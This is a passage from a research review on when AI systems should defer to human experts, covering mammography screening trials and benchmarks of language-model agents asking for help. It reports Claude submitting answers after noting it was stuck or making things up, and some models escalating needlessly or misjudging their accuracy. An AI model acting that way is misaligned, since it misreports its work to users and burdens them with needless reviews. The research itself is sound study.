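A less demanding remedy is to show people extra information only in the cases where it is likely to improve their decision. Giacchetta and colleagues work out the best rule for choosing these cases. For each case, they subtract the person's expected error with the information from the expected error without it. If a doctor errs on 30% of certain cases without a model's prediction and 20% with it, the prediction has a value of 0.10. If the prediction raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, its value is −0.05 and the system should hide it. When the system can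 show information in only a limited share of cases, it should start with those where the value is highest and positive.

To estimate these values, a developer needs decisions on the same cases from some people who saw the information and others who did not. The resulting policy suits an average person. If the estimates are bad, it can do worse than never showing the information, but Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on that harm. For example, if the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimates is 0.1 and the system shows information in a quarter of cases, the policy can add at most five percentage points to the error rate.

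People who can ask for help when they want it are not good at telling when they need it. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, the abstract of a research seminar, describes people who could pass images to an AI but often passed the wrong ones because they misjudged which images were hard. Training helps some people. After Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag taught crowdworkers with selected examples, about half could correctly identify where an AI tended to fail. In two user studies by Giacchetta and colleagues, a learned policy for when to show people information did better than, or about as well as, letting them choose when to see it. The policy's advantage may have been limited because people seemed less willing to follow a prediction they had not asked for.

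Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, ran a larger experiment with advice that appears only when it is likely to help. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Each person assessed 50 defendants. In most groups, people could then see an algorithm's estimate for some or all of the defendants and revise their own. A policy trained on earlier participants' estimates showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's.

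The error is the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1. The linear score is 1 minus the error. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, so it penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones.

| When people saw advice | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | n/a |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
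| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.60 | about 0.80 | n/a |

People accepted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only some of the time, even if those times were random. They seem to have taken advice more seriously because it was rarer. But random advice did not improve scores more than constant advice did. Scores improved further only when the system also picked the right moments to give advice. Even then, people beat the algorithm on only one of the two scores.

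The policy also changed which mistakes people made. With it, they wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as likely to break them, compared with 38% with constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who did break their terms, compared with 42% with constant advice. A court that cares more about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

Participants in Noti and Chen's study still judged every case, so the method saves no time on its own. It could be useful after deferral, to decide which deferred cases should come with the model's answer. Usually only a minority should, because a good policy defers the cases where the model's answer is least useful.

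### When people see the AI's answer

Most experiments on humans and AI in medicine test AI that gives advice. One of the main dangers of such advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when your own evidence should lead you to reject it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

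A common suggestion for preventing this is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60%, then 50% and finally zero.

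The accuracy of the final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Only six of the 48 people said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The accuracy of the answers that participants gave before seeing the AI's did not fall significantly in any block. They lost accuracy only after they looked at the advice. This supports sending deferred cases without the model's answer, as Leibig and colleagues did in their simulation. But participants' confidence in their first answers did fall, so bad advice on some cases may affect how people approach the next ones. The AI in this laboratory test also went from excellent to always wrong within 40 cases, which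 is much harsher than most real failures.

People can also trust an AI too little, as clinicians did in several of the studies that Campagner and colleagues examined. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, people were right only 81% of the time, although the AI advising them was right 90% of the time. A person who cannot tell when the AI is right will reject some correct advice and accept some wrong advice.

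*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an analysis that updates itself as studies appear, covers 420 papers. In it, combinations scored 0.53 standard deviations above humans alone but 0.35 below the better of human and AI.

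These averages come from many kinds of system, so they do not predict how well a deferral policy will do. For example, an expert who never sees the model's answer cannot wrongly accept or overrule it. But the pattern supports involving people only where they are better than the model. An organisation that shows experts the model's answer on deferred cases, as in the Spanish screening trial, should expect both errors to return.

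### Losing practice

All of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Over months, experts who leave work to an AI might also lose skill. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths during some examinations. It compared only examinations done without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

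The AI in the colonoscopy study assisted doctors during the examination, and they may have come to rely on its prompts. Under deferral, experts still decide without prompts, which should protect them from this habit. But they lose practice on routine cases and no longer regularly see what normal looks like. The study did not measure the effect of this loss. If it does weaken experts' judgement, the developer's estimate of e, based on answers collected before the system went live, will be too high, and the policy will defer too much. To detect this, the organisation would have to keep testing its experts, for example by giving them some routine cases with known answers.

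## Has dividing the work between AI and doctors improved screening?

The strongest evidence on dividing cases between AI and doctors comes from breast screening. In three prospective studies covering about 600,000 women, radiologists who used AI on current patients found 15% to 29% more cancers than radiologists without it. But the AI decided exams by itself in only one study, and none of the studies assigned exams based on whether the AI or a radiologist would judge them better. Studies of old records come closer to learned deferral, although they provide less evidence about what happens in a clinic.

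All of these studies count recalls. A programme recalls a woman for further tests if her exam looks suspicious, and the recall is a false positive if she turns out not to have cancer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers catch.

### Replaying old mammograms

Leibig and colleagues chose the two thresholds for decision referral by checking how well the AI and a radiologist did together on past German exams. They then tested several settings on 82,851 exams from two other screening sites.

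| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | n/a |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | n/a |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, fewest readings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In the main setting, the combination beat the radiologist alone and the AI alone on both measures. But the comparison was with a single radiologist, and the German programme uses two. The data also contained only cancers that the programme had found, so the two readers together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. Nobody can tell from these records how the AI would have handled cancers that both readers missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study.

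CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns from past cases when clinicians do better than an existing AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe the method, which they published in *Nature Medicine* the following year. It works in four steps:

1. The developer collects past exams. For each one, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the woman had cancer. It does not need the image.
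2. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed among women with and without cancer, separately for those the clinicians recalled and those they did not.
3. From these estimates, it calculates at each score whether the clinicians or the AI would do better. The developer decides how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.
4. When a new exam arrives, the AI scores it. If clinicians do better at that score, they decide the case without the AI. Otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

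Suppose the AI classifies exams scoring near 0.2 as normal. If clinicians decided those exams instead, they would catch an extra 2% of all cancers but needlessly recall an extra 0.5% of all healthy women. If sensitivity and specificity count equally, CoDoC defers these exams to clinicians because the gain in sensitivity is larger than the loss in specificity. For exams scoring near 0.01, clinicians might catch only an extra 0.1% of all cancers and needlessly recall an extra 1% of all healthy women, so CoDoC uses the AI's decision.

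The second step also smooths the estimates. When past data include few cancers, many pairs of thresholds look equally good, but some will do badly on new patients. Smoothing narrows the choice to one pair. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this helped when they had little data, but on the large UK dataset it made almost no difference compared with searching for thresholds directly.

In their UK test, Dvijotham and colleagues ran CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Cases that CoDoC deferred went through the usual procedure, in which two people read the exam and a third may make the final decision. Readings per exam fell 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per thousand women, while about the same share of cancers was found. They report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in their preprint, 96.1% for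 the usual procedure and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply a reduction closer to 20%.

Deferring to one reader instead of two took only 0.15 readings per exam and gave a specificity of 96.5%, but sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for the usual procedure. Using one reader therefore saved much more work but missed more cancers.

CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI's specificity was much lower than the readers'. CoDoC wasn't given patients' ages, so the AI's score evidently contained some information about age. But CoDoC can't distinguish between exams with the same score, whereas the networks that Raghu and colleagues trained on retinal photographs predicted errors from the image.

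Deferral doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and it improved three of them. For the other two, which were the strongest, the researchers fitted a policy to the test cases themselves to find the best result any policy could achieve using only the AI's score. Even that was hardly better than the AI alone. A hospital with enough past cases could run the same check before paying for a deferral system.

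No analysis of old records can show how accurate radiologists would be under deferral. The English radiologists read every exam without AI. Under deferral, they would see mostly the exams that CoDoC predicted they would judge better than the AI, and a different mix of cases can change how accurate people are. Nor can analysis recover every cancer among women whom only the AI would have recalled. These women had no further tests at the time, so a cancer appears in the records only if someone found it later.

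*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) makes a similar point about its own replay of breast ultrasounds. A replay can count the model's errors on the cases it keeps, but the quality of the final decisions also depends on who reads the deferred cases, what further images they can get and how they resolve disagreements. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the CoDoC research "purely theoretical" and say that none of it took place in a real clinical setting.

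### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. A later German study, PRAIM, examined how radiologists used a newer version of the same system. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

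Two radiologists read every exam, as usual, and could choose for each one whether to use software that showed the AI's results. The AI tagged about 57% of exams as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist using the software judged one of these exams normal, a warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The AI group contained the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the software. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate in this group was 6.7 cancers per thousand women, 17.6% higher than the 5.7 per thousand in the other group. The recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per thousand in the AI group and 38.3 in the other.

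The adjustment matters a great deal because the study did not assign women to the groups at random. Some radiologists used the AI software to get through the exams tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per thousand, so more than half of the reported gap comes from correcting for this habit. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but randomly assigning the women would have been more convincing.

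The radiologists' disagreements with the AI are more informative than the averages for the question of who should decide. In the AI group:

| Disagreement | Recalls | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI warned, and the radiologist changed a "normal" verdict | 541 | 204 | 3 |
| AI tagged the exam normal, but radiologists recalled the woman | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

The whole AI group averaged about seven recalls per cancer found. So when the AI was confident that an exam was normal, human readers found very few cancers that it had missed and recalled many healthy women for extra tests. These figures leave out any cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed.

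The radiologists accepted only 48% of the warnings they saw (1,077 of 2,233), although the assumption was that they would accept them all. It will be clearer whether they were right once the researchers know how many of the women whose warnings they rejected later developed cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Compared with the group without AI, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, and the radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers in the table, about 1% of those found in the AI group. But this is another replay, which assumes that radiologists would have judged the remaining exams just as they did when they read all of them.

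### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence on outcomes because it assigned women to groups at random. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on 105,934 women screened at four sites in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, the AI system Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

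The AI also helped radiologists read the exams. They could see its score from the start. On exams with a score of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but only after looking at the images without the marks, which gives some protection against automation bias. For the 1% of exams with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

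| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per thousand women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per thousand women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. The detection rate rose by 29%, while the false-positive rate was almost unchanged. Removing a second reader is unlikely to uncover more cancers, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. The trial can't confirm this, because the women in the AI group got both changes.

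Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers did not become much more common with about half as many readings, but it does not show that AI reduced them.

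The trial took place in one region of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening exams, so a programme with newer staff might get different results.

A radiologist still read every exam in the MASAI trial, so coverage, the share of cases the AI decides alone, was zero. The AI determined only whether an exam got a second reading, which is the only part of the design that resembles deferral.

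The same rule can also send different exams to a second reader after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the AI, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past exams. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%, so more of these cancers would get two readers with the newer version. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not yet see. The AI therefore seems to pick up something that human readers do not.

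### Leaving low-risk exams unread

In the Spanish AITIC trial, the AI decided low-risk cases by itself, and radiologists using the AI procedure read only the remaining third of exams. Every woman also had a standard double reading, so the trial compared both procedures on the same women.

According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, the detection rate was 15.2% higher with the AI procedure, at 7.3 per thousand women instead of 6.3. The recall rate also rose, by 14.8%, and the trial did not meet its goal of showing that recalls would increase by no more than a set amount.

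Whether the extra recalls are acceptable depends on the programme. Cancers and recalls rose by about the same proportion, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. But a clinic still needs staff to carry out the extra tests, and most of the additional women recalled went through a worrying wait and turned out not to have cancer.

The increase came mainly from ordinary digital mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 cancers per thousand women and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. That is about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. Both rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. The workload fell by a similar amount with both methods.

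In the hypothetical calculation from PRAIM, recalls had instead fallen by 15%. The AI procedure in Spain never recalled a woman with a low-risk exam, so every recall came from the third of exams that radiologists read. Radiologists must therefore have recalled many more women from that third than the standard readers did. The AI's support may have made them more suspicious, or they may have recalled more readily because they knew that the AI had already removed the low-risk exams. Cancers were also about three times as common among the exams they read as in screening generally. The two studies used different AI systems in different countries, so the comparison is rough. Still, a replay cannot detect this kind of change in human behaviour.

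The paired design removes differences between groups of women, and the standard reading could reveal cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared. But because every woman also had a standard double reading, nobody relied on the AI's result alone, and the trial cannot compare interval cancers as MASAI did. If the AI procedure missed a cancer, the standard reading could still find it before it became an interval cancer. A programme that left two-thirds of exams unread would not have that protection.

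### Sorting by risk or by who judges better

All three prospective studies sorted exams by the AI's suspicion score. In MASAI, exams that scored in the top tenth of the scale got a second reader. PRAIM's developers set their thresholds so that the AI would tag about 60% of exams as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. None of the studies used an estimate of how well the radiologists would judge a particular exam, which the optimal rule requires.

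For the lowest-risk exams, a policy that compared the AI with radiologists would probably make little difference, because it would still leave most of them with the AI. The AI is nearly always right about these exams, and radiologists add little, as the 95 recalls per cancer in PRAIM show.

Risk is a poorer guide among the more suspicious exams. In a hypothetical example, two exams both score 9. In the first, the woman has a scar from an earlier operation, and the radiologist can compare the new images with old ones. The radiologist is right about such exams 95% of the time and the AI 80%. The second shows faint specks of calcium, and the AI is right about such exams 90% of the time and the radiologist 85%. MASAI's rule treats the two exams alike, and so would CoDoC, because it has only the score. The optimal rule would defer the first exam to the radiologist and let the AI decide the second.

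Sorting by risk also gives the most human attention to the exams with the highest scores. That is sensible if radiologists are good at telling real cancers from false alarms in those exams. If they are not, their time might do more good on doubtful exams with lower scores. The warnings that radiologists rejected in PRAIM could help settle this once follow-up is complete.

The three studies also don't show complementarity, because none of them reports how the AI would have done alone. They show only that radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that also tested the AI alone, suggests that this comparison is not enough. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while the AI alone found 2% fewer, which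 still met the trial's standard for being no worse. If an AI can come that close by itself, a deferral system has to outperform both the AI alone and the radiologists alone to justify the radiologists' time.

No prospective trial of a learned deferral policy in breast screening seems to have appeared by December 2026. Research on other medical images is at a similar stage. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readers' answers, although CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded decisions. Their study is also a replay of recorded answers. It covers 14 conditions on 324 chest X-rays and pools the answers of up to ten radiologists into a single "expert".

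Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone in that test, at 92.0% accuracy. When the policy could also show the radiologist the AI's answer on a deferred case, accuracy reached 97.5%. But a version given only the condition in question, and nothing about the individual X-ray, did equally well. The policy had apparently learned which reader was better at which disease, and a hospital could get the same benefit from a short list matching conditions to readers.

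According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), England launched a much larger screening trial in November 2026 to assess whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection. The £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

Testing learned deferral would require a different comparison, such as a trial that randomly assigns women to a learned deferral policy or to ordinary sorting by risk. The policy could be trained on records like AITIC's, which already contain much of what CoDoC needs for training because they include an AI score and a standard double reading for every woman. Both groups would need the same number of readings per woman, because otherwise a better result might only reflect more work by radiologists.

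## Do language models know when to call on a person?

An agent built on a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, often many in a row, such as running commands, searching files and filling in forms. It defers by escalating, which means asking a person a question or requesting a decision partway through a task. A deferral policy makes one choice about each mammogram, but an agent could stop and ask at any step. As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?*, every command an agent runs is also a choice not to ask first.

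An agent also has to notice that there is something to ask about. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, give the example of a request to count the "quick pit stops" in a database, where nothing defines how short a quick stop is. If the agent picks a number, the query runs without an error and returns a plausible count. Only the person who made the request knows the right cutoff, so better database skills wouldn't help the agent find it. Side information made the expert's answer more accurate in the medical examples, but here the agent can't determine the right answer without it.

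### When a question is worth asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compare the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake. If the agent's chance of being right is p, it should ask when

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

Under Chow's rule for rejecting cases, an agent should ask a person when the expected harm of a wrong guess exceeds the burden of asking. Suppose a question takes five minutes of a colleague's time and a wrong guess takes 40 minutes to repair. The agent should then ask if its probability of being right is below 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should go ahead, because the expected repair time is four minutes, less than the five minutes needed to ask. If a wrong guess would delete records that take 40 hours to restore, the threshold rises to 99.8%, and the same agent should ask.

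The damage from an error also depends on when it happens. If the agent makes a wrong assumption at the start and someone has to redo four hours of work, the threshold is 97.9%. Questions are therefore worth more early on, but that is also when the agent has read the least, and a few more minutes of searching might settle the matter without taking anyone's time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out this trade-off for a small model that can hand over to a stronger one mid-answer.

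The formula makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If the estimate is ten points too high, an agent with a threshold of 87.5% will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 77.5%. At a true chance of 80%, it saves a five-minute question but causes eight minutes of expected repairs. The second assumption is that the person is always right. That is reasonable when the agent asks what the person wants, but not when it asks whether a command is safe. If the person can be wrong, the first term changes from 1 to the person's chance of being right, as in the optimal rule for single cases.

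### Gaps that appear once the work has started

HiL-Bench, the test that Trinh and colleagues built at the company Scale AI, measures whether agents notice missing information. It has 300 tasks from two existing tests, half of them in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators altered each task so that it had three to five gaps:

- In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing, such as the cutoff for a quick pit stop.
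- In 36%, the request is ambiguous. For example, people disagree about which countries count as "the Middle East".
- In 22%, two instructions conflict. One request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill by guessing, such as the usual number of times to retry a failed connection. They kept a task only if the reference models almost always failed it without help and at least one model usually solved it when given all the information.

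Agents discover most of these gaps while working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it had only the description of a database task, and it asked about 61% when it had full access to the database.

Another language model, not a person, handled the agent's questions. It compared each one with a list of the gaps in the task. If a question targeted a gap, the agent received the missing information. Otherwise it received the words "irrelevant question".

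The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each cover a different gap. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it covers the same four gaps by asking five questions, its Ask-F1 is 80%.

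Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts per task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Across both kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% with full information, but only 4% to 24% if they had to judge when to ask. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: agent decides when to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: agent decides when to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
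|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

Part of this collapse occurs because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. Database tasks have about four gaps each, and Claude asked about 61% of them. If it had a 61% chance of asking about each gap, independent of the others, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. That is close to the 39% it solved. Where a partly correct result has some value, missing one gap in four would do less damage than these scores suggest.

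The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked one or two questions per task and otherwise relied on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to count. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this for one category of failures, in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. It occurred in 45% of these failures when Claude had nobody to ask and 40% when it could ask, so access to help made little difference, though each figure is based on only 20 failures.

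Unlike a real colleague, the simulated one is never tired or busy and always has the right answer. It also rejects broad questions that a real colleague might answer with "which part do you mean?", and in a check against human judgments it recognised only 91% of valid questions. A model with low precision may therefore be less annoying to work with than its score suggests.

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks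 and 17 on software tasks, and it solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, so training seems to have taught something more general than a list of typical gaps. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

These rewards include a penalty for taking up the colleague's time. Even without the bonus at the end, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. That suits a colleague who doesn't mind three useless questions for each useful one. An organisation with busier experts would need a larger penalty.

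Newer models do far better than those in the April paper. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the top scores in early December 2026 were 80% for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 77% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38% and GPT-5.4 scored 10%. The scores seem to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, but Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Progress is also uneven, with Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent addition, at 50% and Gemini 4 Argon at 62%.

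The best models no longer have the large gap seen in April 2026. It is less clear how they closed it, because the leaderboard scores do not show how many questions each model asked. A model could have improved by detecting missing information more often, by asking more about everything, or by making better use of the answers. Some newer models may also have been trained on the tasks, since two-thirds of them are public.

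### Weighing a mistake against a question

An agent that detects its own uncertainty still has to determine whether asking a person is worthwhile. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this step separately with eight models from four families. The models predicted real decisions people had made: whether guests cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a secondary check.

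Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, such as that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose either to act on it or to pass the case to a person. By varying the accuracy in the hint, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass on half its cases. The last column of the table uses the formula above to show how many times as bad as a question an error would have to be for this threshold to be right.

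| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost of an error that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 questions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 questions |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 questions |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 questions |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 questions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 or 13 questions |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The last two models escalated so often that, on the fitted line, they would still escalate more than half the time even at complete certainty. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-mini escalates as if an error were twice as bad as an escalation, and the smaller GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. A company that replaced the first with the second, and changed nothing else, would give its staff far more cases to review.

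The researchers removed the hints and measured how often each model escalated, then found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same rate. They used this figure as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Because the estimate is inferred from behaviour, it is only as reliable as the fitted curves. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although the models' real accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

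GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true figure of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment. It would therefore have escalated many of the wrong cases, even though its estimates were accurate on average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to align the models' decisions with a stated cost. They told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the optimal rule.

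| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen made little use of the cost unless it could also reason about it. Longer reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so its escalation decisions did not improve. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the others.

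Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations. Each one subtracted the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied that by the cost of an error, and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating. If the accuracy is 91% and an error costs four times as much as escalating, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. If an error costs 20 times as much, the result is 1.8, so the model should escalate. After this training, nearly all of the model's decisions were optimal at every error cost the researchers tried, and also on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training.

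The method carries over to new subjects because the calculation is the same for hotel bookings and films. A model trained only to copy the right decisions for hotel bookings might have learned habits that work only there. But the prompt included the model's likely accuracy, and without this information the share of optimal decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up a figure for its accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right. At very high or low penalties, the made-up figure mattered less because almost any estimate led to the same choice.

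The training therefore taught the model to weigh costs but not to judge its own accuracy. A developer using the model needs another source for p, such as a record of how often the agent was right on similar tasks. An agent working through an unfamiliar codebase rarely has such a source. It also faces more than two options at each step, and the cost of its errors is seldom known in advance.

### How often agents ask in practice

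Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence from half a million user sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but the data do not show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

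Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, to request missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. When users interrupted Claude, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude probably should have asked for some of this information itself. A Claude model sorted the reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

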